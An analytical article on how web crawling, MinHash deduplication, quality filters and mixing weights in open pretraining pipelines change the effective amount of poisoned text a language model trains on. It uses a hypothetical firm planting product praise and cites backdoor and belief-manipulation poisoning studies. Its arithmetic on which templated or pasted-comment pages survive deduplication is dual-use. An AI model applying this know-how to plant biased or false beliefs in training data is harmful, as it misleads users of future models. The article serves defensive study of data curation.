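# How deduplication, quality filtering and source weighting change the effective dose of poisoned pretraining text

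## How web text becomes training data, and what a poison dose is

Data poisoning is the practice of planting text in a model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Large language models are an obvious target because most of their training data comes from web pages, which anyone can publish. Crawlers fetch only some of the web, and developers discard most of what the crawlers fetch and repeat some of the rest during training. The effective dose is the amount of poisoned text the model trains on after these steps. It is usually far smaller than the amount published, but it can make up a larger fraction of the training data than the published text did of the web.

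### Pretraining and two kinds of poisoning

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The developer collects trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Nobody marks the text as true or false. A later stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Poisoners care about pretraining because repetition affects what the model learns there. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it.

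Suppose a firm that makes coffee grinders publishes 5,000 pages praising its own grinder as the best one to buy, hoping that next year's chatbots will repeat the advice. This is plausible. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in periodic snapshots. According to Common Crawl, search marketers already use its rankings of web domains to judge their "AI visibility".

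The firm is attempting untriggered poisoning, which means shifting the model's ordinary answers without a secret phrase. Zhang, Rando and colleagues call this belief manipulation in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They planted dialogues in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival, such as HP printers to Epson's, or stated a false fact, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They counted the attack as a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. Such an attack can reach every user who asks about the topic.

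A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted one that makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attacker can choose a phrase that hardly anyone else has ever written, so almost nothing in the training data contradicts what the poisoned text teaches. The grinder firm's pages, however, have to compete with everything else on the web about coffee grinders.

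### From crawl to training mix

The crawl determines which pages are available. In the mailing-list thread *Mixture of questions*, Common Crawl's engineer Nagel (2023) explained that the number of addresses sampled from a domain depends on its harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the web's links connect other domains to it. In an earlier thread, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Nagel (2022) mentioned a cap on addresses per host or domain and a random factor in the choice of new ones. Text extraction then turns each page's code into plain text and removes menus, adverts and other boilerplate that the model would otherwise learn to reproduce.

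A language check keeps pages in the languages the developer wants. FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token open dataset, includes a page only if a small classifier scored it at least 0.65 for English (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Rule-based filters discard pages with crude signs of junk, such as a blocked address, too few words, too many symbols or the same line repeated many times.

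Near-duplicate removal discards mirrors, reprints and repeated crawls of one page, because copies waste training time and encourage the model to memorise. Developers usually use MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of two documents to estimate how many word sequences they share. A quality classifier, which is a small model, then scores each page by its resemblance to text the developer has chosen as good, in order to select pages that improve the abilities of the model being trained. "Quality" is a loose term here, and Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), describing an earlier open dataset in *Dolma*, say that such filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

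The last step is to set the mixing weights, which determine how much of each source goes into training. This step also aims to make the model more capable. Giving a source extra weight means upsampling it, so that the model sees it more often than it occurs in the collected data. In the Dolma toolkit, upsampling just means reading the same files again.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules and a language check leave 38.8 billion, and removing exact and near copies leaves 9.7 billion. The final mix draws on 3.15 billion of them, about one in 80 of the original documents. Many of the removed documents are repeat captures of the same page in later snapshots, so a page's chance of being included at least once is higher than one in 80.

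Developers disagree on the order of the steps and on how strict to be. *Olmo 3* puts the language check after most of the rules. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, removes near-duplicates before filtering, while *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removes them after the quality filter. Strictness varies even more. On one pool of 39.1 billion documents, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that a conventional set of rules kept 32.6%, while their relaxed version kept 87.3%.

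Nearly all of this processing is designed to improve models, not to stop attackers. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to settle FineWeb's design, and judged each choice by benchmark scores. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that such filters are "not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections". If a filter stops the grinder firm, it does so by accident. One exception is the pipeline described in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which has steps aimed at Russian state propaganda, partly in response to a network of more than 190 websites that spread it across Europe.

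Filters also may not stay as strict as they are now. In the experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually beat those trained on every filtered version of it. A developer who is persuaded by that result will filter less. Outsiders may not notice, because companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets, as Penedo and colleagues observe. Public knowledge of these methods comes mostly from open pipelines like the ones above.

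### The dose as a product

The effective dose of a batch of poisoned documents is a product of five numbers:

D = N × c × u × q × r

N is the number of documents published. The factor c is the chance that a document gets through the crawl and text extraction, and u is the fraction left after deduplication. The factor q is the chance of passing the language, rule and quality filters, and r is the average number of times a surviving document appears in training.

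In an example with invented numbers, the crawler fetches and extracts 40% of the firm's 5,000 pages, or 2,000. Deduplication removes half of those as near-copies, leaving 1,000. The filters pass 30% of the remainder, or 300 pages, and the developer shows each one to the model twice, so the effective dose is 600 documents.

Graf and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to make an estimate for comments posted on other people's websites. They multiplied the fraction of pages that carry comments (3.4%), the chance that a comment survives extraction (71.9%) and the chance that the page then passes curation (5.5%), and got 0.13%. The first factor wouldn't apply to the grinder firm, because it publishes its own pages, and the other two would have different values.

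Multiplying the factors like this is valid only if each one is conditional on the document having reached that stage. The factors are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make the answer badly wrong. The cap on addresses per domain makes c depend on N, because once a site is past its cap, doubling its pages does not double the number fetched. Extraction also affects filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same filters and deduplication on text from three extraction tools, and only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one tool. A survival rate measured with one tool is therefore weak evidence of the rate for a developer who uses another.

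The order of steps matters for the same reason. Suppose ten of the firm's pages are near-copies, and each alone has a 30% chance of passing the quality filter. If a developer removes duplicates first, one page remains, and it has a 30% chance of passing. If the filter runs first and the ten chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one page passes, and duplicate removal then keeps one of those that passed. Near-copies tend to get similar scores, so the real difference must be smaller, but it does not disappear.

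How often a document is repeated can depend on the earlier processing steps. One of *Olmo 3*'s illustrations drops the bottom 40% of pages by quality score and repeats the top 5% seven times, so the same score determines whether a page is included and how often it appears. *FineWeb2* uses rehydration, which repeats a deduplicated document according to how many copies it originally had, so copies lost in u can be partly restored in r. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combines two filtered selections of the web without removing the overlap between them, so a page that passed both filters can count twice.

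### Count against share

A dose can be stated as a count (the number of poisoned documents or tokens) or as a share (their fraction of the training set). The firm's 600 documents, at 500 tokens each, come to 300,000 tokens. In a mix the size of *Olmo 3*'s, 5.93 trillion tokens, that is about one token in 20 million.

Whether this is a lot depends on whether the effect follows from the poison's share of the training data or from the number of poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues used a share of 0.1% in most of their attacks, which in *Olmo 3*'s mix would take nearly 12 million pages of that length. If the share determines the effect, the firm has wasted its money. Souly and colleagues argue that for backdoors the number of documents determines it. The 250 documents that sufficed in their experiments held some 420,000 tokens, not far from what the firm has, so if they are right, the firm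 may have enough.

Curation can also move the count and share of poisoned pages in opposite directions. If a filter keeps 10% of ordinary pages and 20% of poisoned ones, a million ordinary pages become 100,000, and 1,000 poisoned pages become 200. The number of poisoned pages falls by 80%, but their share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The enrichment ratio is the survival rate of poisoned text divided by the survival rate of ordinary text, here 20% over 10%, or 2. Filtering raises the poison's share if the ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. If the share before filtering is s and the ratio is E, the share afterwards is sE / (1 − s + sE), which is very nearly sE when s is small. The combined ratio for successive steps is the product of their individual ratios, provided that each is measured on the text left by the previous step.

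Thinking in ratios changes the look of some steps. Duplicate removal sounds like bad news for a firm that publishes 5,000 similar pages. But *Olmo 3*'s three rounds of it removed 75% of all web documents, so a firm that lost only half of its pages there would come out with twice the share it went in with. (Repeat captures of the firm's own pages would go too, which makes so favourable an outcome less likely.)

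In one real case, Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates by comparing all 96 snapshots with one another, starting from the newest, which left only about a tenth of the text from a 2013 snapshot. That tenth contained proportionally more adverts, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text than the nine tenths they had removed. Removing duplicates had therefore reduced the amount of such text but raised its share of the snapshot. They switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately. Adverts aren't poison, but they closely resemble what the grinder firm writes.

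### The dose of the other side

For an opinion or a disputed fact, the poison's share of the text on that subject may matter more than its share of the whole training set. Nearly all of those trillions of tokens have nothing to do with coffee grinders. The text that counters the firm's pages is the much smaller body of reviews, comparisons and complaints about the same product. The same processing steps also change the effective dose of this opposing text, but by different amounts.

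Suppose other people have written 1,000 pages that rate the grinder as mediocre, against the firm's 5,000. The crawl takes 40% of both, leaving 2,000 of the firm's pages and 400 of the others. Independent writers seldom copy one another, so duplicate removal keeps 90% of their pages but only half of the firm's. That leaves 1,000 against 360, and the firm's lead shrinks from 5 to 1 to 2.8 to 1. The quality filters then keep 30% of the firm's pages, which are neatly written, and 10% of the independent reviews, many of which are rough forum posts. The firm ends up with 300 pages against 36, a lead of more than 8 to 1, although only 6% of the pages it published remain.

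Those rates are invented, but the open pipelines give some reason to expect unequal treatment. The quality filter of Li, Zhou and colleagues removed pages from online communities at well above its average rate. The crawl is also uneven. Common Crawl obeys websites' instructions to keep crawlers out and tries not to overload servers, and according to its statistics page, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. If the sceptical reviews are in forum threads and on the sites of large magazines, both steps could reduce their number.

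The balance between poisoned and correct text seems to affect a model's answers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on altered facts. The models gave the poisoned answer 5–9% of the time at a poison ratio of 0.1, 27–33% at 0.5, and more than 55% at 0.9 and above. The rate at 0.5 was below half, perhaps because the models had already learned the correct answers.

Prior knowledge may not be the only factor. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports training models from scratch on problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a randomly corrupted one. The smaller models did no better than chance, but one with 86 million parameters favoured the right answer 59% of the time. So equal doses need not have equal effects, and correct answers may have a slight advantage. Relying on this advantage against the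 grinder firm would be rash, because its 5,000 pages all repeat the same false claim rather than making random errors.

Sometimes little opposing text exists. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in web training data, found that state outlets supply up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A government publishing in that language probably meets far less contradiction than a grinder firm does in English. *TildeOpen LLM* gives a similar reason for treating Russian pages on certain topics differently: the law suppresses alternative views, so the text is one-sided before any filter runs.

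## The arithmetic of near-duplicate removal

The fraction of the grinder firm's 5,000 pages left after deduplication (u in the dose formula) could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to nearly 1. It depends largely on how similar the pages are to one another, but also on the developer's settings and on whether the developer later puts copies back, as some do.

### Exact matches and repeated strings

The method that needs the least computation is to keep one document per web address. This removes repeated captures of a page but leaves copies at other addresses. Penedo and colleagues tried it on FineWeb after removing near-duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot, and it cut the dataset from 20 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. Most of the text at that stage therefore came from extra captures of addresses already in the dataset.

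Exact document matching computes a hash, a short number, from the whole text of each document and discards any document whose hash has already appeared. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open 70-billion-parameter model from the Institute of Foundation Models, says this step removed about 17% of 48.83 billion documents. Changing one character changes the hash, so a page that prints the current date looks new at every capture.

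Exact-substring removal cuts repeated passages of 50 or more tokens (roughly 40 words) and leaves the rest of each document alone. To find them, the developer builds a suffix array, an index of every position in the collection sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so repeated strings end up side by side. If the firm's pages contain the same sales pitch word for word, most of them lose the pitch and keep their lists of specifications. RefinedWeb, an open dataset that served as a model for FineWeb, combined this method with MinHash, while FineWeb uses only MinHash.

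A developer could also compare documents by meaning. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar content, and the developer removes documents whose lists nearly match. In principle this would catch 5,000 rewordings of one advertisement that have no phrase in common. Zilliz's *Дедупликация данных в масштабе триллионов*, an article from a database company, describes the method as accurate but says it needs a lot of computation at scale. The method could also remove independent documents, because twenty reviews by different people who reach the same verdict on a grinder may look like duplicates. FineWeb, FineWeb2 and K2-V2 all rely on MinHash.

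### How MinHash compares two pages

MinHash starts by cutting each document into overlapping word sequences. FineWeb uses five-word sequences, so "this grinder is quiet and easy to clean" gives four, from "this grinder is quiet and" to "quiet and easy to clean". The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. If two pages have 300 sequences each and share 200, they have 400 different sequences between them, and s is 0.5. For pages of equal length, a similarity of 0.5 means that two thirds of each page's sequences are shared. At 0.75 the share is 86%, and at 0.3 it is 46%.

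Counting shared sequences for every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash estimates s from short fingerprints. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the software records only the smallest number for each page. For the two pages above, the smallest number overall is equally likely to come from any of the 400 different sequences. The pages have the same minimum exactly when that number comes from one of the 200 sequences they share, so the chance of a match is 200/400, which equals s.

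FineWeb does this with 112 hash functions, which gives each document a fingerprint of 112 numbers, and divides them into 14 bands of 8. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability s^8, and all 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s^8)^14, so the chance of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The bands also reduce the number of comparisons, because the software groups documents by the numbers in each band and compares only those that match in at least one band.

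Other developers choose different band settings. RefinedWeb, for example, used 450 bands of 20 numbers. *PUFFER* (2026), which describes a system for deduplicating growing collections, gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − s^R)^B for B bands of R numbers. The following table applies it to both settings.

| Similarity s | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09% | practically 0 |
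| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | practically 100% |

Penedo and colleagues knew that RefinedWeb's cut-off was sharper, but accepted a blurrier one because 112 numbers per document require much less computation and storage than 9,000. A 5% chance is small for a single pair of pages, but the blur matters a great deal for a publisher with thousands of pages.

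Sequence length also matters. *K2-V2* used sequences of 13 words, after converting the text to lower case and stripping punctuation. One changed word can alter 13 of these sequences but only five of FineWeb's, so two pages with scattered differences get a lower similarity under K2-V2's definition.

### From matching pairs to clusters

Page A can match B, and B can match C, even if A and C have no band in common. Penedo and colleagues put all three in one cluster and keep one randomly chosen document per cluster. They built FineWeb with DataTrove, their open processing library. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese web text, lists DataTrove's four stages: compute the fingerprints, find the matching pairs, join them into clusters, and keep one document per cluster.

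Because of this chaining, publishing more pages can hurt a publisher. If a publisher has n pages and any two match with probability p, each page has (n − 1) × p matches on average. The calculation that follows is based on FineWeb's published settings. It is not a measurement, and FineWeb's developers did not make it. It assumes that all pairs are equally similar and that each pair matches independently of the others.

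At s = 0.5, p is about 5.3%, so each of 1,000 pages has about 53 matches. That is far more than it takes to link them all. The 1,000 pages should merge into one cluster, of which one page survives, even though about 95% of the pairs do not match directly. At s = 0.3, each of 1,000 pages has only about 0.9 matches on average, so the pages form many small clusters and about 540 survive. But if the firm publishes 10,000 such pages, each has about 9 matches, nearly all of them join one cluster, and only about two survive.

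The independence assumption fails badly, though, for one common kind of templated page. Suppose the same fixed passage fills two thirds of every page and the remaining third is unique. Every pair then has a similarity of 0.5, as before. Two pages can agree in a band only if, for all eight hash functions, each page's smallest number comes from the fixed passage. A page has a (2/3)^8, or 3.9%, chance of meeting that condition in any one band, and a 43% chance of meeting it in at least one of the 14. The other 57% of pages match nothing, however many the firm publishes. The average is still 53 matches per page, but the pages that have any matches average about 125.

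| Similarity s | Pages published | Average matches per page | Left if matches are independent | Left if one fixed passage causes all the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5,000 | 3,860 | 1 | about 40 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 53 | 1 | about 570 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.9 | about 540 | about 970 |
| 0.3 | 5,000 | 4.6 | about 50 | about 4,860 |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 9.2 | about 2 | about 9,700 |

Real pages presumably lie between the last two columns. Pages assembled from a shared pool of paragraphs, with different paragraphs shared by each pair, are closer to independence because each new page can link pages that were previously separate. Pages that differ only in a place name or a price are so similar that, under both assumptions, near-duplicate removal will delete almost all of them. Publishing a large volume of lightly edited copies therefore fails as a strategy. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether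 volume works for loosely similar pages, and a test on real templated pages would be more informative than either column.

The developer's clustering rule can matter as much as the publisher's writing. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a multilingual pipeline that applies the same 14 bands of 8 to sequences of characters, but treats a matching pair as duplicates only if at least 80% of the full fingerprint also agrees. Two pages with a similarity of 0.5 that match in one band would agree on about 54% of their 112 numbers, so this added check would almost always reject them as duplicates. All 1,000 pages would survive a procedure that differs from FineWeb's in one step. With RefinedWeb's bands, each of those pages would have about 0.4 matches on average, and nearly 800 would survive on the independence assumption.

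LLM360's *why legacy bucket unionization breaks lsh minhash dedup*, a post from the open-model project behind K2-V2, argues that most MinHash pipelines are wrong to merge clusters by chaining, because this discards documents that are not duplicates of anything they keep. It proposes keeping as many documents as possible without keeping any two that agree in a band. In the example of A, B and C, both A and C would stay. On a collection of 1.62 billion documents, the usual merging produced one cluster of 28.8 million, while the best variant of the proposed method had none larger than 1.9 million and kept 64 million more documents. That variant also reran the matching with several sets of hash functions, so the change of clustering rule accounts for only part of the difference. Still, a cluster of 28.8 million is too large to consist of versions of one page, which suggests that chaining joins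 loosely related documents in practice.

If developers adopt the proposal, publishers of loosely similar pages benefit. If matches are independent, roughly 100 of 1,000 pages at s = 0.5 would survive instead of one.

### Removal within a snapshot or across all of them

A page that stays online can appear in many of FineWeb's 96 snapshots, which date from 2013 to 2024. The number of copies left after deduplication therefore depends heavily on whether the developer compares documents across snapshots or only within each one.

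Penedo and colleagues expected that removing near-duplicates across all snapshots would give better models. Doing so left 4 trillion of some 36 trillion tokens, and a 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of those did little better than one trained with the duplicates left in, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and training on these matched RefinedWeb's performance. To find out why, they examined a 2013 snapshot in which the text kept after removal across snapshots contained a disproportionate amount of advertising. A model trained on this kept text did worse than one trained on a deduplicated version of the removed text.

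They attribute the benefit mainly to breaking up huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents. Clusters of fewer than about 100 documents often consist of ordinary pages that the crawler fetched repeatedly. Reducing those to one copy means that junk with no duplicates makes up a larger share of what remains.

Those training runs were short, however, and short runs reveal little of the harm from repetition. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. A random sample of 1 billion tokens would contain almost no repeats, but in a sample of 1 trillion, most documents would appear several times, up to eight. A developer who trains on all of FineWeb repeats a long-lived page many more times than the 350-billion-token tests did.

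*FineWeb2*, which covers languages other than English, uses the same MinHash settings but removes duplicates across all snapshots, separately for each language. Its developers trained models in nine languages on 350 billion tokens each, before and after removal. Removal generally improved performance, by amounts that varied widely between languages. The developers agree with the earlier finding that global removal can favour junk. To counter this, they record how many documents each cluster had, so that they can repeat the better documents later.

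*PUFFER* checks each new release of a dataset for duplicates, both within the release and against all earlier ones. A firm that reposts the same pitch after every crawl would gain nothing from the reposting in a dataset built this way.

Other developers compare each document with only part of the dataset. Zyphra, an AI company that merged DCLM and other open datasets into its own, reports that DCLM's developers split their data into ten shards and removed duplicates only within each shard. Zyphra still found a cluster of nearly a million near-duplicate documents in DCLM, apparently from advertisements. Sharding alone would leave at most ten copies of a page, one per shard, so the original method must also have failed to match most of these documents with one another.

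### Putting copies back

Rehydration can partly undo the collapse. It assumes that people copy and preserve what they value. *K2-V2* calls the number of years a document persists "a simple but effective quality signal". Its developers want every repetition in training to be deliberate.

They took their rule from *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024), which deduplicated 99 Common Crawl snapshots together with 14 other sources. A web document with no near-copies appears once, one with 2 to 5 copies appears 3 times, one with 6 to 100 copies 5 times, one with 101 to 1,000 copies 8 times, and one with more than 1,000 copies 10 times. A document with 60,000 copies therefore appears only twice as often as one with 60.

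The sample entry on the *TxT360* dataset page is a shopping blog's post about LG's OLED televisions, with 166 copies in 57 snapshots. Global removal reduces these to one copy, which the rule then raises to eight. Removal within each snapshot could have kept up to 57.

The evidence for the rule is thin. *K2-V2* calls the weights heuristic and says that small preliminary experiments informed them. Tang and colleagues report that the upsampled dataset beat FineWeb on several key metrics in a comparison using 1.5 trillion tokens from each. But the two datasets also differ in their filters and deduplication, so the result is weak evidence for the repetition weights in particular.

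*FineWeb2* objects that the rule's weights are hand-picked for one dataset. In a smaller collection, the same kinds of documents would form smaller clusters and get different weights. It also objects that the rule gives the most repetitions to the most-copied pages, which were generally worse than average when judged by FineWeb2's own filters. For French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the documents with no copies and the most-copied 0.1%, and the smallest share of documents with a moderate number of copies. Most of the languages checked showed the same U-shaped pattern.

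Their own weights are based on these removal rates. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, every size above the overall removal rate gets 1, and the rest fall in between. This weighting clearly improved performance beyond what deduplication and filtering achieved. *Fine PT-PT Web* uses simpler weights that rise in proportion to cluster size, with a cap for very large clusters, which its developers regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate.

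The objection seems right, and *K2-V2* contains some support for it. Its developers found that their clusters of 1,000 or more documents were mostly disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other templated text, and they give these clusters the highest weight. Text from clusters of more than 1,000 makes up less than 0.01% of their training mix, while web text with at least one near-copy, including versions with generated questions and answers attached, makes up about 49%. The top weight therefore has little effect on a typical model, but it gives a publisher whose pages form one of those clusters ten repetitions instead of one.

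### The grinder pages under each policy

Suppose the crawler captures all 5,000 of the firm's pages in each of 12 snapshots, which makes 60,000 copies. The result of deduplication depends on whether the pages are similar enough to merge into one cluster or each matches only its own later captures.

| Policy | Copies if all pages merge | Copies if no two pages merge |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 60,000 | 60,000 |
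| Removal within each snapshot (FineWeb) | up to 12 | 60,000 |
| Removal across all snapshots | 1 | 5,000 |
| Global removal, then the *K2-V2* weights | 10 | 25,000 |
| Global removal, then weights like those of *FineWeb2* | 1 to 10 | 5,000 to 50,000 |

Under FineWeb2's method, the merged pages would probably fall near the bottom of their range, because a cluster of 60,000 belongs to the most-copied tail, which gets a weight of 1 in French. The range for unmerged pages is harder to narrow because it depends on how often pages with about 12 copies pass the filters for that language.

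The firm's share of the dataset varies less than these counts because each policy also changes the dataset's size. With FineWeb's totals, removal within snapshots leaves 12 copies in 20 trillion tokens, or 0.6 per trillion, and global removal leaves one copy in 4 trillion, or 0.25 per trillion. The firm's share is thus 2.4 times as high under removal within snapshots, although its count is 12 times as high. If a developer repeats the smaller dataset five times to train on as many tokens, the model sees the single copy five times, and the difference in count also falls to a factor of 2.4.

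For pages that do not merge, removal within snapshots increases the firm's share of the dataset. Its 60,000 copies stay while the dataset shrinks from 36 to 20 trillion tokens, an enrichment ratio of 1.8. Global removal deletes eleven of every twelve copies but also eight ninths of all the text, so the firm's share falls by only a quarter.

Rehydration weights need the same correction. *TxT360* holds about 5 trillion tokens after deduplication, and its recipe expands them to more than 15 trillion, so the average piece of text appears about three times. A document with a weight of 10 gets roughly three times its share of the deduplicated data, and one with a weight of 3 roughly keeps its share. A page that the crawler saw only once, such as a review in a forum thread that soon disappeared, loses about two thirds of its share, although no one judged it to be bad.

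### Pasted comments and copied news

Document-level matching compares whole pages, so it rarely detects a short text pasted into many different pages, as in the comment attack that Graf and colleagues studied. If a comment accounts for 100 of the 1,000 word sequences on each page where it appears, and the pages are otherwise unrelated, any two of them have a similarity of about 0.05. FineWeb's chance of matching them is below one in a billion. Even among a million such pages, almost none would match.

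Methods that work on passages could find the comment. Exact-substring removal would catch it if it contained 50 identical tokens in a row, and some developers remove repeated lines or paragraphs. Penedo and colleagues tried three versions of line removal across all snapshots, on top of removal within each one. The first kept a single occurrence of every repeated line, the second spared lines of fewer than ten words but dropped documents left with fewer than three sentences, and the third targeted repeated runs of three lines. These versions removed between 78% and 85% of the tokens, and each produced worse models than leaving the lines alone. FineWeb therefore includes none of them, which leaves it with no deduplication step that would remove a pasted comment.

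Deduplication also removes repeated copies of the evidence against a poisoner. Suppose a news agency reports that the firm's grinder overheats, and 300 newspapers reprint the report. Deduplication reduces the 300 copies to one. If the firm's 5,000 pages also collapse to one, the ratio of reports to firm pages improves from 300:5,000 to 1:1. If the firm's pages are too different to merge, the ratio falls to 1:5,000. In that case, rehydration restores few of the lost copies. Under the K2-V2 weights, with everything captured in a single snapshot, the report would appear 8 times and the firm's pages 5,000 times. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much syndicated news real pipelines remove, so the size of the effect is unknown.

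Deduplication reduces the number of copies of encyclopedia articles in the same way, and it matters which copy survives. If five of 100 near-identical copies of an article contain an altered sentence, FineWeb's random choice has a 5% chance of keeping an altered copy and removing the 95 that contradict it from the snapshot's data. *K2-V2* reduces this risk by keeping a copy from a curated source, such as Wikipedia's own release, over any copy from the web crawl. Among web copies it prefers more recent documents, which favours both corrections and late alterations.

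## How published training recipes weight Wikipedia and other favoured sources

Deduplication cuts an encyclopedia article to one copy or a few. The mixing weights then determine how often the model trains on it. Early recipes weighted Wikipedia heavily, which would help its articles outweigh false claims made elsewhere. Current open recipes differ widely. In the main stage of Olmo 3's training, a Wikipedia article is weighted only slightly more than a web page of the same length.

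### From mixture weights to repetitions

Training recipes usually give each source's share of the training tokens. The average number of times the model sees each document in a source is

r = w × T / S

where w is the source's share, T is the total number of training tokens and S is the number of tokens in the source. If a source of 4 billion tokens makes up 1% of a run of 1 trillion, the model reads 10 billion tokens from it, and r is 2.5. A value below 1 means that training skips part of the source.

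Wikipedia's share has fallen as training sets have grown. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later open dataset, according to Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Developers of the first large models partly offset this by repeating Wikipedia during training. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists Wikipedia as 3% of a 300-billion-token run, with 3.4 passes over its text. (The paper's rounded figure of 3 billion tokens for Wikipedia's size would give 3.0.) Common Crawl text made up 60% of the run but got only 0.44 passes, so a Wikipedia article counted nearly eight times as much as a web page of the same length. For Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, it counted a little over twice as much.

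| Recipe | Wikipedia's share of training tokens | Repetitions of Wikipedia | Repetitions of Common Crawl text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3% | 3.4 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA | 4.5% | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| *K2-V2* | 0.9%, plus 0.88% for an extended version | about 2.4 to 4.9, without the extended version | about 1.5 |
| *Olmo 3*, main stage | 0.04%, including Wikibooks | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The K2-V2 figures are estimates because the developers give source sizes in words rather than tokens. Wikipedia's 0.9% of 12.25 trillion tokens is about 110 billion tokens, drawn from 15 billion words in 323 language editions. If a word averages 1.5 tokens, r is 4.9, and if it averages 3, r is 2.4. The higher average is plausible for many editions because the developers designed their tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) mainly for English and Arabic. Their stated rule for curated sources doubles the weight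 of documents that had copies, but this doesn't explain repetitions this high, since nearly all of the Wikipedia text comes from articles without copies.

The extended version adds to each article the summaries of all the articles it links to. The main text of each article is repeated roughly one more time, but its summary appears once for every article in the set that links to it, so the model may train on the opening of a much-linked article thousands of times. The extended set holds 46 billion words and Wikipedia itself only 15 billion, so at least two thirds of the set must be these summaries.

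*Olmo 3*, by contrast, left more than a third of its Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents out of the main training stage. Its pool held 6.67 million of them, and the final mix includes at most 4.24 million. The same mix repeats web pages about mathematics 4.5 times and program code 3 times. The developers argue that a source too small to affect a run of trillions of tokens is better kept for midtraining, a shorter second stage. Reading-comprehension questions that another language model wrote from Wikipedia passages make up 3% of the 100-billion-token midtraining mix, which is 75 times Wikipedia's share in the main stage.

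Another 5.9% of the midtraining mix consists of multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from Reddit posts and comments. The developers chose forums on academic subjects and included the questions because they raised scores on knowledge benchmarks. Reddit therefore has about twice the weight of Wikipedia at this stage, although anyone can post there and its content may be no more reliable than the rest of the web.

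The age of the Wikipedia text also matters. *Olmo 3* uses a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023 with web pages collected up to the end of 2024. *K2-V2* combines Wikipedia from late 2023 with web pages up to July 2024. If the grinder firm launches its product in spring 2024, K2-V2's web data can contain its advertising, but giving Wikipedia more weight cannot help, because the snapshot predates any article that might contradict the advertising.

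### Repetition by quality score in Olmo 3

Most of the repetition in Olmo 3's web data depends on a quality classifier. After deduplication, the developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, scored each page for quality, and split each topic into 20 equal-sized buckets by score. This gave 480 groups of pages, each with its own repetition rate.

The developers set the topic weights first. They trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and fitted equations that predict benchmark results from the mix. They then searched for the mix with the best predicted results, subject to a limit on how often any source could repeat. The chosen mix gave much more weight to science and software pages, which reduced the share of other subjects. A page about coffee grinders is likely to fall into a topic such as home and hobbies, so it would probably be repeated fewer times than a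 programming page with the same quality score.

A curve then sets the repetitions within each topic. Let x be a page's position in its topic, from 0 for the lowest quality score to 1 for the highest. The curve is

f(x) = C × (x − a)^p × e^(λ(x − a)) for x ≥ a, and 0 for x < a

The developers set a to 0.4, which discards the bottom 40% of every topic. They then looked for values of C, p and λ that make the area under the curve equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available, and that keep the average height over the top bucket to at most 7. Each bucket's repetition rate is the curve's average height over that bucket.

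Suppose a topic supplies 55% as many tokens as its pool holds, the average for all of Olmo 3's web text. One curve that meets the conditions, with p = 2 and λ = 0, includes the top bucket about 2.5 times, the bucket from the 75th to the 80th percentile 1.1 times, and the bucket just above the median 0.12 times, or about one page in eight. A steeper curve could include the top bucket up to 7 times.

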